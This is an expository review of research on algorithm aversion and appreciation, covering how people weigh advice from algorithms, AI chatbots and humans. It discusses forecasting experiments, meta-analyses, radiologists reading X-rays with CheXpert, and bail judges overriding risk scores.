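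People may forgive a human error because they expect the human to learn from it. Participants rated human forecasters as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, and the model as better at weighing information consistently. A fixed formula can't learn, so it is fair to take one bad forecast as a sign of more to come. But its good forecasts are also a sign of more good ones, and people seem to have given those less credit.

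*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites Renier and colleagues, who found that people lose trust faster in an algorithm that errs than in a human who does, whatever the context or severity of the error.

### Algorithm appreciation

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave everyone the same advice (163 pounds, one pound below his true weight) and let them revise their guesses. Half were told the advice came from an algorithm, and half were told it was the average of other people's guesses. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those guesses.

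The researchers measured the weight on advice, which is how far people moved from their first estimate toward the advice, as a percentage of the gap between the two. Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, is advised 163 and settles on 153 has given the advice a weight of 50%. On average, people gave the advice a weight of 45% when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from people. Logg and colleagues call this preference algorithm appreciation. They found it again when people predicted how songs would do in the charts (37% against 21%) and how attractive one stranger would find another (38% against 26%).

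Logg and colleagues described the attraction experiment to 119 researchers, mostly from the field of judgment and decision making, and offered a prize for accurate predictions of the result. On average, the researchers wrongly predicted that people would give human advice 14 points more weight than the algorithm's.

### Why the two results can both be true

Participants in the 2019 paper had never seen the algorithm make a mistake. Before seeing any forecasts, participants in the 2015 paper also either preferred the model or were indifferent between it and a human. Logg and colleagues complain that other researchers cite the 2015 paper as proof that people generally distrust algorithms, when it is about what people do after seeing one err.

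Logg and colleagues also reran part of the airline experiment with 403 people, none of whom saw any forecasts first, so the rerun covers only the part of the 2015 design in which nobody sees an error. When the alternative was their own forecast, 66% bet on the model, compared with 88% when it was another participant's. Some of what looks like distrust of machines is people's preference for their own judgment, which also makes them discount advice from other people.

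The two teams measured different behaviour as well. A person who believes that she and the model are equally accurate should, as a rule, average the two forecasts, which means giving the model's a weight of 50%. But if she has to bet everything on one of them, she may well pick her own, and the researchers will count her as having rejected the algorithm. An all-or-nothing choice can turn a slight preference into complete rejection. Some real decisions are like that, since a judge cannot half release a defendant, while a sales forecaster can easily move part of the way towards a computer's figure. (Researchers have also tried letting people adjust the algorithm's forecast, as a remedy for aversion.)

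Even people who prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's can give it too little weight. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues told participants that the human advice came from one randomly chosen person and the algorithm's from the estimates of 314 people. Participants gave the human advice a weight of 24%, when one other person's guess deserves about 50%. They gave the algorithm's advice 34%, but underused it by much more, because an average of 314 guesses deserves nearly 100%.

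The two terms can therefore describe the same person. Suppose someone moves her estimate a third of the way towards an algorithm's excellent forecast. Researchers would call this appreciation if they compared her with people who moved less after getting human advice, and under-use if they compared her with the best she could have done.

### Whether the task matters

Castelo and colleagues proposed in 2019 that aversion depends on the task. According to *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people resist algorithms more when a task seems subjective or involves emotions, because they think algorithms ignore individual circumstances. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* reports that, in the 2019 study, people's willingness to rely on an algorithm depended more on how well they believed it worked than on their discomfort with it.

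Logg and colleagues' matchmaking result fits this account poorly, because they chose romantic attraction as the most subjective task they could think of. But the task still had something like a right answer, since people were predicting a stranger's reaction, not deciding whom to date. Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* describes a suggestion by Castelo and colleagues that people accept algorithms more easily when deciding for someone else than for themselves. That might explain the matchmaking result, but it doesn't explain the results for guessing a man's weight or a song's chart position, because those guesses aren't decisions for anybody.

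### What the meta-analyses settle

Two large reviews in 2025 pooled hundreds of results on whether people prefer AI or humans. Both expressed the preference as Cohen's *d*, the average response to AI minus the average response to humans, divided by the standard deviation. Positive values mean people prefer the AI.

In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) combined 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They argue that people prefer AI only when they see it as more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. Where both conditions held, people modestly preferred AI (*d* = 0.27). Where either was missing, they preferred humans by a larger margin (*d* = −0.50). If responses follow a bell curve, a *d* of −0.50 means a randomly chosen response to the AI would be less favourable than a randomly chosen response to the human about 64% of the time.

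The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives results for each combination of the two conditions, with eight outliers removed. The last column shows the range in which 80% of new results should fall.

| AI seen as more capable | Personal treatment seen as necessary | Average *d* | Range for 80% of new results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
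| No | Yes | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| No | No | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

The second row covers tasks where people think the AI is better but still want a human. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as a task that people will leave to AI, and therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis as ones where they resist it. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, attributes this resistance to people's wish to be seen as unique and their feeling that an AI can't grasp their own situation, however much data it has learned from.

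The ranges are so wide that a new study could easily find mild aversion even where both conditions for appreciation hold. The framework therefore describes the average of many studies better than it predicts the result of the next one.

Qin and colleagues also tested a rival account close to Castelo and colleagues' idea. Thirteen people rated how analytical and how emotional each of 93 decision contexts was. Neither rating significantly helped predict appreciation, whether paired with the other rating, with capability or with the need for personal treatment. Emotion alone seems to matter less than whether people want an adviser to treat them as individuals.

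However, the review can't settle the dispute over errors. Qin and colleagues tested whether the results varied with more than a dozen features of the studies, including the type of AI and the country's unemployment rate, but not with whether participants had seen the AI err. Seeing errors presumably makes an AI seem less capable, which would fit the framework, but the researchers did not test this. The review also covers no articles published after 2022, so it provides little evidence about chatbots.

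In *Not all AI is created equal*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 effects from 76,142 consumers over two decades and found a small average aversion to AI (*d* = −0.21). By the same bell-curve calculation, a randomly chosen response to AI would be less favourable than one to a human about 56% of the time. Aversion was stronger in transport and public safety than in business and management. It weakened over time and was close to zero in the most recent years, particularly for judgments of the AI's competence.

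The two reviews contradict each other about robots. Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded most negatively to robots, while Qin and colleagues found that people appreciated robots more than algorithms with no physical form. The teams gathered different studies and measured different responses, which could explain the contradiction, but at least one of these patterns probably doesn't hold in general.

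### What people say and what they do

Many of the pooled studies measured only attitudes, such as how much people said they would trust an AI. Qin and colleagues found that people showed more appreciation for AI in their attitudes than in their behaviour. A hospital that surveys its doctors before buying software could therefore expect fewer overrides than its logs later record.

Unrealistic study methods can also exaggerate aversion. Zehnle and colleagues found smaller effects in studies with more realistic conditions, and concluded that resistance to AI is often an artefact of how researchers study it. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people split about equally when given a simple choice between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings. Many shifted towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not change their minds.

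The 2015 experiments measured behaviour with money at stake, which makes them stronger evidence than most attitude surveys. Still, choosing once how to earn a few dollars is very different from using a forecasting system at work every day. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) cites a survey of 240 firms in which many did not use algorithms for forecasting, and those that did made smaller errors. The survey suggests that under-using algorithms can make forecasts less accurate, but it can't show that managers had been put off by an algorithm's mistakes, since some may never have tried one.

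### Paying for an AI that makes mistakes

The models in the 2015 experiments each produced a single number. Generative AI produces documents and images, and its failures can be stranger, because it sometimes fails at tasks people find easy and succeeds at ones they find hard. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether mistakes on easy tasks put people off more than mistakes on hard ones.

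In one experiment, 577 American adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. Each person saw one, three or five failures, all on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the right to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what the tool is worth to them.

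People bid less after seeing more errors, which supports the claim that visible errors reduce use, but the drop was small. If the tool succeeded as often in the second stage as in the first, the average reward from using it would be 50 cents times its success rate.

| Failures seen out of ten | Average reward from using the tool | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
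| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

The value of the tool fell by 20 cents from the first row to the last, while bids fell by only 6 cents. So people reacted too little to the errors, if anything. If a few mistakes were enough to turn them against a machine, one would expect bids to have fallen more. They also undervalued the tool most when it was nearly always right. Part of the gap between bids and value may not reflect distrust, since participants had to write the instructions for each diagram themselves, and some people dislike gambling even small amounts.

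Failures on simple diagrams did not lower people's bids significantly more than failures on complex ones. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents respectively. However, among people who rarely read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five failures bid much less if the failures were on simple diagrams. In a questionnaire, failures on simple diagrams did make people's expectations of AI less favourable, another case where attitudes and behaviour did not match.

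Anthis and colleagues had no human diagram-maker for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether people would have forgiven a person more readily.

### Trusting an assistant that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, went further and tested an assistant that gave only wrong answers. Participants first answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for. On the first four questions it was always right, always wrong or, in some experiments, right half the time. On the fifth it always disagreed with the participant.

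Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation and others did not. The table shows how many adopted the AI's answer to the fifth question, depending on its record on the first four.

| Fifth question | Told the correct answers? | AI had been always right | AI had been half right | AI had been always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
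| One they were unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| One they had confidently got right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| One they had confidently got right | No | 38% | – | 48% |

People who learned the correct answers trusted a bad assistant less, as the 2015 result predicts. Those who did not learn the answers followed it about as often as a perfect assistant. The difference between 38% and 48% in the last row was not statistically significant.

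An algorithm's errors reduce trust only if people find out about them. In the 2015 study, the researchers revealed the right answer after every forecast, which rarely happens outside a laboratory. A doctor can often see at once that an alert is false. But a judge finds out about mistaken releases, not mistaken detentions, so if visible errors drive aversion, she would come to distrust low risk scores in particular.

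Many people were slow to stop trusting the AI even when they were shown the correct answers. After its first four answers were all wrong, 61% still accepted its fifth when they were unsure of their own. Given how unsure they were, about 40% would have switched by chance. They rated this assistant as wrong very often (5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7). Since there were only two possible answers, they could have done well by picking the one it argued against. Participants who never learned the correct answers also rated the always-wrong assistant as wrong more often than the always-right one, but they followed both equally.

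These experiments used GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired, and a chatbot that argues for its advice differs from a formula that outputs a percentile. When Jones and colleagues replaced the conversation with a one-line hint, people followed the advice much less. A plausible explanation may make people more likely to forgive a machine's errors, or at least overlook them.

The final experiment came closest to testing whether people forgive humans more than AI. Jones and colleagues gave some participants an AI adviser (this time GPT-5) and others a human adviser recruited from the same pool of volunteers. Both kinds of adviser were assigned answers to argue for, and everyone learned the correct answers. Participants accepted the AI's fifth answer 90% of the time if its earlier answers had all been right and 55% of the time if half had been right. For human advisers, the figures were 51%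 and 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A poor record therefore reduced trust in the AI far more than trust in a person, which fits the 2015 explanation. But people trusted the human advisers less to begin with. These advisers often explained correct answers badly, and they made false statements in 35% of the conversations where they were arguing for the truth, compared with about 5% for the AI. The researchers also did not tell participants whether their adviser was a human or an AI, and about half of those talking to a human thought it was an AI. In 2015, people often abandoned a better algorithm for a worse human, but here the AI with the mixed record still persuaded people at least as often as the humans did.

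## Too much weight on one's own judgment

People discount advice from other people as well as from algorithms, so much under-use of algorithms has nothing to do with the adviser being a machine. Research cited in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) finds that people typically move towards another person's advice but still give too much weight to their own first judgment.

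### How much weight advice deserves

The weight on advice, the measure that Logg and colleagues used, has a simple formula:

weight = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a shop manager expects to sell 40 coats next week, sees an algorithm's forecast of 60 and settles on 46. The forecast was 20 coats above her estimate and she moved up by 6, so she gave it a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the forecast, and 1 would mean she adopted it.

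Whether 0.3 is too low depends on how accurate she and the algorithm are. Assume that neither of them tends to guess too high or too low, and that their errors are independent, so that knowing how far off one is tells you nothing about the other. Let σ_h be the typical size of her error and σ_a the typical size of the algorithm's (strictly speaking, these are standard deviations). If she gives the advice a weight of *w*, the average squared error of her final estimate is

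(1 − *w*)²σ_h² + *w*²σ_a²

Raising *w* shrinks the first term and increases the second. The total is smallest where its slope is zero, which is where −2(1 − *w*)σ_h² + 2*w*σ_a² = 0. Solving for *w* gives

best *w* = σ_h² / (σ_h² + σ_a²)

If her typical error is 10 coats and the algorithm's is 5, the best weight to give the algorithm is 100/125, or 0.8. The table shows how much worse she would do with other weights.

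| Weight on the algorithm | Typical error of the final estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 (her own estimate) | 10 coats |
| 0.3 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 |
| 0.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.8 (best) | 4.5 |
| 1 (the algorithm's forecast) | 5.0 |

Her own estimate is useful even though it is twice as far off as the algorithm's, because independent errors partly cancel out. But if she gives the algorithm a weight of 0.3, she does much worse than if she had copied its estimate. She would have to give it a weight of more than 0.6 to do better than copying.

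A weight of 0.3 would be right if her typical error were only about 3.3 coats. She is acting as if she were three times as accurate as she is. She could do this even if she had no opinion about algorithms.

By the same formula, an inaccurate algorithm should get little weight. If its typical error were 20 coats, the best weight would be 0.2, and 0.3 would be too much. So a low weight is evidence of under-use only if someone has measured how accurate both the person and the algorithm are.

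### Moving part of the way

Choi and colleagues measured how much weight people give to pension advice from an AI. In spring 2024, they asked 400 employees in South Korea, who all bore the investment risk in their real workplace pensions, to divide an imaginary pension balance among eleven investment products. Participants saw each product's past returns and risk, and chose a portfolio. They then saw an AI's recommended portfolio beside their own and could revise their choice. Their cash bonus depended on how their final portfolio performed in a simulation.

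The researchers adapted the weight-on-advice measure to portfolios by calculating how much of the recommended change each person made. Of the 400 participants, 81% revised their portfolios, and 95% of those moved towards the advice. The average weight on advice was 0.51 among those who revised and 0.41 across all participants.

Each participant was randomly shown either an aggressive recommendation from GPT-4 Turbo or a cautious one from GPT-4o. The aggressive one put 40 percentage points more of the balance into high-risk products. People who saw it ended up with about 14 points more in those products than people who saw the cautious one. Over the whole portfolio, about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into people's final choices. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference.

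Many participants thought too highly of their own portfolios. 27% said that their first portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's, but this was true for only 3% of participants. Those who wrongly believed this moved about 14% of the way from their portfolio to the recommended one, compared with 26% for everyone else. But the researchers asked the question after people had made their final choices, so some may have come to think highly of their first portfolio because they had already decided to keep it.

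A weight of 0.41 is hard to call under-use here, because the task had no right answer. The two AI models gave very different advice based on the same information, and each model's own answers varied. Asked the same question 100 times, GPT-4o gave its most common portfolio only 16 times. Anyone who knew that would have had good reason to move only part of the way toward the advice. The experiment also had no human adviser, so it can't show whether people would have moved further toward a person's advice.

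### Cadets, aircraft and the label "aversion"

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared AI and human advisers in an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Army's officer academy. The cadets had to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. The study compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

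Participants learned to tell the aircraft apart by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had to identify ten more aircraft under time pressure, with some features partly or fully hidden. The first five of these ten were easier, and participants could still work out the right answer from what they saw.

After each first answer, participants usually got a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. In about one round in nine, they got no advice and could not change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still in testing, and randomized whether its advice was right.

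Kahn and colleagues report these results for AI advice in the easier rounds:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice ("automation bias") | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected correct advice ("algorithm aversion") | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The percentages don't support the apparent findings that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they followed bad advice, and that cadets were less prone to automation bias but just as averse to algorithms.

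Each percentage is a share of all the rounds with AI advice, but the advice was wrong in only about half of them. The rate at which people followed wrong advice when they got it was therefore about twice as high as the rate in the table. Kahn and colleagues estimated this rate at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, using a statistical model of only the rounds with wrong advice.

The same correction makes the rejection rates implausibly high. If the advice was correct in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds, then 229 rejections would mean that cadets rejected correct advice almost 90% of the time. Someone can reject correct advice only if their first answer was wrong, so the cadets would have had to get almost 90% of their first answers wrong in those rounds. Guessing between two options would get about half of them right, and the cadets had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in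 practice rounds.

The 229 rounds therefore almost certainly include many in which the cadet's first answer was right, the AI agreed and the cadet kept it. Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they switched to it, so agreeing with the AI from the start would count as rejecting it. Calculating the real rejection rate would require knowing how often the first answers were wrong.

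The finding about wrong advice is sounder. Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did, and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and attitudes to AI. However, cadets changed their answers less often whoever the adviser was, which was sensible because they were much better at the task. The public had identified only 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing.

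Even a correct count of how often people rejected an algorithm's advice would not show that they were averse to algorithms, because, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, someone who keeps her answer may simply be confident in it. The best test of aversion is whether people were more willing to change their minds when the advice came from a human.

| Share of answers changed | After AI advice | After human advice |
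|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| Public | 12.1% | 11.1% |

Both groups switched slightly more often for the AI than for the human analyst, although neither difference was statistically significant. The study's summary statistics give overall switching rates about twice as high, 14% and 23%, and the study does not explain why. If people stuck to their answers because they disliked algorithms, they should have switched more often for the human analyst. Confidence in their own answers, or reluctance to change them, fits the results better.

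The cadets did respond to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They changed 8.5% of their answers when it was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the public made almost no distinction. The cadets' response was reasonable given what they knew, but both kinds of adviser were right only about half of the time, so people would have lost little by ignoring them.

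### Knowing something the algorithm doesn't

The formula for the best weight treats a person's typical error as fixed. In practice it varies, because people sometimes have private information, meaning facts missing from the algorithm's data. The shop manager may know that roadworks will close her street next week. Her estimate then deserves much more weight than usual, and the algorithm's forecast deserves less.

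People seem to be bad at adjusting how much weight they give their own judgment. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) found that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, giving their own much the same weight whether or not they know something useful. The researchers call this naive advice weighting.

Suppose the manager always gives the algorithm a weight of 0.5, and it forecasts 60 coats for each of two weeks. In the first week, she guesses 40 for no particular reason and settles on 50, when she should have stayed close to 60. In the second, she guesses 20 because of the roadworks and settles on 40, when she should have stayed close to 20. She used the algorithm too little in the first week and too much in the second, but anyone who looked only at her average weight would think she was using it sensibly.

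Balakrishnan and colleagues asked people online to predict demand for 20 products with help from an algorithm's predictions. Naive weighting raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

Two further experiments tried to reduce this error. In one, the researchers showed people which facts the algorithm used, but not how it combined them. People became better at judging when and how to depart from it, and prediction error fell by 25%. In the other, the researchers discouraged averaging and had people adjust the algorithm's prediction only for their private information, which reduced error by 34%. With this approach, the manager would start from 60 coats and subtract the sales she expects to lose to the roadworks. In the first week, she would have nothing to subtract, so she would leave the forecast alone.

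This makes it harder to say what is wrong with someone who gives an algorithm too little weight on average. Telling the manager to trust the algorithm more would improve her forecasts in ordinary weeks but worsen them when the street is closed. The researchers knew when people in the experiment had useful private information, but it is much harder to find out whether a doctor or judge who overrode an algorithm had any.

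### Radiologists and the same X-ray

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied how professionals combine an algorithm's predictions with their own knowledge. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients, estimate the probability of various abnormalities and say whether each needed treatment or follow-up.

The radiologists always saw the X-ray. In some cases, they also saw predictions from CheXpert, an AI that estimates the same probabilities from the X-ray alone. In others, they also saw the patient's clinical history, such as the doctor's notes and laboratory results. In the rest, they saw either both or neither.

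Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The specialists had seen the clinical history as well as the X-ray, which put the AI at a disadvantage, but it was still more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

Clinical history brought the radiologists' probabilities 4% closer to the specialists' verdict. The AI's predictions brought no significant improvement on average, although most radiologists would have done better by copying them. The radiologists did take the predictions into account, and seeing them brought their own probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate, and only 13% thought it was unlikely to help in practice.

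To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared what the same radiologist said about the same patient with and without the AI. They described how a radiologist combines the two sources with an equation:

log(final odds) = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × log(own odds)

The odds are the probability that the abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of how many times more likely its prediction is when the abnormality is present than when it is absent. A perfectly rational radiologist would have *b* and *d* equal to 1 and would count only the information the AI adds to her own reading.

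In the version of the equation that fitted best, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of an abnormality at 20%, and the AI then provides independent evidence that makes it four times as likely, in terms of odds. She should raise her estimate to 50%, but with these weights she ends up at only 30%. (The 0.26 is not comparable with the manager's 0.3, because the best value here is 1 however accurate the AI is.)

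The radiologists must have made another mistake besides giving the AI too little weight. If that were their only mistake, they would still have adjusted their judgments in the right direction, and the AI should have helped a bit in every kind of case. Instead, it made them less accurate when its prediction was uncertain and when they had been confident that nothing was wrong. Those losses cancelled out the gains in other cases, such as those where the AI predicted with high confidence that an abnormality was absent.

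The radiologists' second mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain abnormality. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability at 40%, and the AI puts it at 30%. Taken alone, the AI's 30% is evidence for the abnormality, since it is three times the usual rate. If she treats it as independent evidence, she will raise her estimate above 40%. But she has already taken the shadow into account, and the AI gave a lower probability from the same X-ray, so she should probably lower her estimate.

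The radiologists' answers fit this pattern. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, while a perfectly rational radiologist with the same information would have lowered them.

Overlapping information also changes the best weight for the shop manager. If ρ is the correlation between her errors and the algorithm's, the formula becomes

best *w* = (σ_h² − ρσ_hσ_a) / (σ_h² + σ_a² − 2ρσ_hσ_a)

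If her typical error is 10 coats, the algorithm's is 5, and the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the algorithm's estimate rises from 0.8 to 1. Her own estimate then adds nothing, because it cancels out too little of the algorithm's error to make up for the error it introduces. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* that the benefit of an AI's advice depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows.

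Simply persuading radiologists to trust the AI more might therefore do harm as well as good, because they would make better use of its confident predictions but also overreact more to the uncertain ones. The AI's effect also varied between radiologists, and 48% of them did better with it on average.

CheXpert dates from 2019, and ignoring a more accurate AI would do more harm. The radiologists also saw only 50 examples of CheXpert's predictions before they started, so the experiment can't show whether months of working with it would have corrected either mistake.

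Agarwal and colleagues calculated how a hospital should divide the work if radiologists continued to make both mistakes. They found that it should leave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who could not see the AI's prediction. If radiologists learned to combine the AI's prediction with their own assessment correctly, the hospital should show them the prediction in many more cases.

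## How to tell whether an override was right

Researchers could check the radiologists' answers because five specialists had assessed every X-ray. Bail decisions have no such answer key. Experts could review the case file, as pharmacists do with overridden drug alerts, but they would only be making another prediction. Only the defendant's behavior after release would show whether the judge was right, and nobody can observe that if the judge detains him.

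### The missing outcomes

It is hard to tell whether an override was right because outcomes are known only for some decisions, and the people whose judgment is in question determine which ones. This is called the selective labels problem. Suppose a judge and an algorithm would each release 80 of the same 100 defendants, but not the same 80. If the judge decides, we can't observe what the defendants whom only the algorithm would release would have done if freed.

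| | Defendants | Missed court or rearrested |
|---|---|---|
| Both would release | 70 | 7 |
| Judge releases, algorithm would detain | 10 | 3 |
| Judge detains, algorithm would release | 10 | unknown |
| Both would detain | 10 | unknown |

Ten of the judge's 80 released defendants got into trouble, a rate of 12.5%. The algorithm's 80 would have included the seven from the first row plus an unknown number from the third. If only one of those ten detained people would have got into trouble, the algorithm's rate would have been 10%, and the judge's overrides did harm. If six would have, its rate would have been about 16%, and her overrides were worthwhile. The court's records look the same in both cases. (The last row doesn't matter, because both would have detained those people.)

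The algorithm can look better than it is if we fill the gap by assuming that the ten detained people would have behaved like released people with similar scores. The judge may have detained them because of something the score leaves out, such as a threat to a witness. In that case they were more dangerous than their scores suggest.

### Learning from lenient judges

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) estimated the missing outcomes from differences between judges. They studied a large, unnamed city in the mid-Atlantic region of the United States. Its bail court runs day and night with a rotating staff, so people arrested at the same time and place are assigned to judges almost at random.

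Suppose one judge releases every defendant with a low risk score, while a stricter judge detains a fifth of such defendants. Nobody can observe what the detainees would have done if released. But both judges see similar defendants, so the lenient judge's results show how low-scoring defendants behave when all of them are released.

Often no judge releases everyone in a group, so the researchers estimate what would happen if one did. They plot each judge's misconduct rate (the share of released defendants who miss court or are rearrested before their case ends) against the share of the group that the judge releases. They then fit a straight line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. The estimated misconduct rate was 13.8% for the 84% of defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, compared with 14.7% for all defendants. By repeating this for other score cutoffs,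 the researchers estimate how the algorithm would have done at any release rate from just under 70% to 100%.

Each judge can then be compared with the algorithm:

ΔM = *M*_j − *M*_s(j)

Here *M*_j is the misconduct rate among the people judge *j* released. The cutoff *s*(*j*) is the risk score at which the algorithm would release the same share of defendants as she did, and *M*_s(j) is the estimated misconduct rate among the people it would have released. If a judge releases 84% of defendants, the misconduct rate among those released is 17%, and the algorithm's estimated rate is 13.8%, then ΔM is 17 − 13.8, or 3.2 percentage points. A positive ΔM means the judge did worse than the algorithm.

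Comparing the judge and the algorithm at the same release rate separates her skill from her leniency. Suppose a judge agrees with the algorithm about who is riskier than whom but is more cautious, and releases only the safest 70%. She overrides 14 recommendations in every 100 cases. But the algorithm would release the same people if its cutoff were moved to 70%, so her ΔM is zero. A judge's ΔM can differ from zero only if she chooses different people than the algorithm would at her release rate. Without this adjustment, strict judges would tend to look skilled just because they release only the safest defendants.

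### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of being rearrested, and recommended detention when the rearrest score was 6. Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations.

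On average, these overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points compared with following the algorithm at the same release rates. The overall misconduct rate was 15.9%, so the overrides accounted for about one in seven cases. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random.

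A judge does worse than random only if the people she detains are on average safer than those she releases. The averages imply that this happened across the whole court. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. If the rate would have been 14.7% with everyone released, it would have been only about 9% among the 17% who were detained. The researchers point out that releasing everyone would then have lowered the misconduct rate.

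However, that result is sensitive to small errors in the 14.7%, which comes from extending a line beyond the data. The 14.7% has a standard error of one percentage point, and an error of that size would move the 9% by about six points. The share of judges who did worse than random is also imprecise, and could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to over 95%.

The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is much better supported. In one check, the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst possible behaviour by everyone she detained. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. When the researchers instead ignored the random assignment of judges and allowed for any behaviour by detained defendants, the share could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

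Bad luck doesn't explain the results either. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, a judge whose earlier record predicted a misconduct rate one point worse than the algorithm's was on average 0.69 points worse in the later half. Still, the estimates for individual judges are too noisy for a court to identify its best judges confidently.

The algorithm was also a simple points system. A machine-learning model using the same facts did slightly better, and beat 95% of the judges.

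### What set the better judges apart

Angelova and colleagues put a judge in the worse group if there was at least a 90% probability that she did worse than the algorithm, and put the rest in the better group. The better group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points lower than the algorithm's, and the worse group's was 3.5 points higher.

The better judges did not override less often than the others, and they overrode at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on the facts the algorithm used. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. No other characteristic, including experience, sex, race, political party and having a law degree, made a statistically significant difference.

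The better and worse judges differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. To isolate this difference, the researchers built a model that predicted each group's decisions from only the facts the algorithm used. The two groups' predicted decisions led to nearly the same misconduct rates. The better judges outperformed the model of their decisions, so the extra information was helping them, while the worse judges did worse than their model.

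Judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, so researchers can see most of what they knew. The worse judges were less likely than the better ones to release people who had no phone number or lived in another state, although neither predicts risk well. They were more likely to release people accused of violence against an adult, although that accusation does predict misconduct. In a survey, they also gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug problems and money.

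The worse judges also reacted to other people's crimes. When they heard the case of a defendant who had been arrested for murder or another serious violent crime while awaiting trial, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the following four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed after such cases. Usually a different judge had released that defendant, and his arrest was almost no evidence about how later defendants would behave.

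Some of the better judges' advantage may come from the conditions they set rather than from better predictions. They ordered supervision or drug and alcohol treatment more often than the worse judges, who more often set money bail. If treatment keeps some people out of trouble, a judge who orders it will have a lower misconduct rate among her defendants even if she is no better at predicting who is dangerous.

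The same difficulty is more serious in a study of parole in Georgia. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examines cases in which parole officers could choose a higher or lower level of supervision than an algorithm recommended. Reoffending fell when officers chose a higher level and did not change significantly when they chose a lower one. The officers may have spotted risks the algorithm missed, but closer supervision could also reduce reoffending among people picked at random. The result suggests that the stricter overrides were useful, but it does not show that the officers were good judges of risk.

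### Whether judges should only predict misconduct

The mid-Atlantic study counts an override as a mistake if it leads to more misconduct at the same release rate. That makes sense only if judges are supposed to rank people by risk alone. The city's bail judges have explicit instructions to consider only the risk of misconduct, so the assumption holds for them. It would be plainly wrong for sentencing, since Virginia's judges had good reason to be lenient to young people with high scores.

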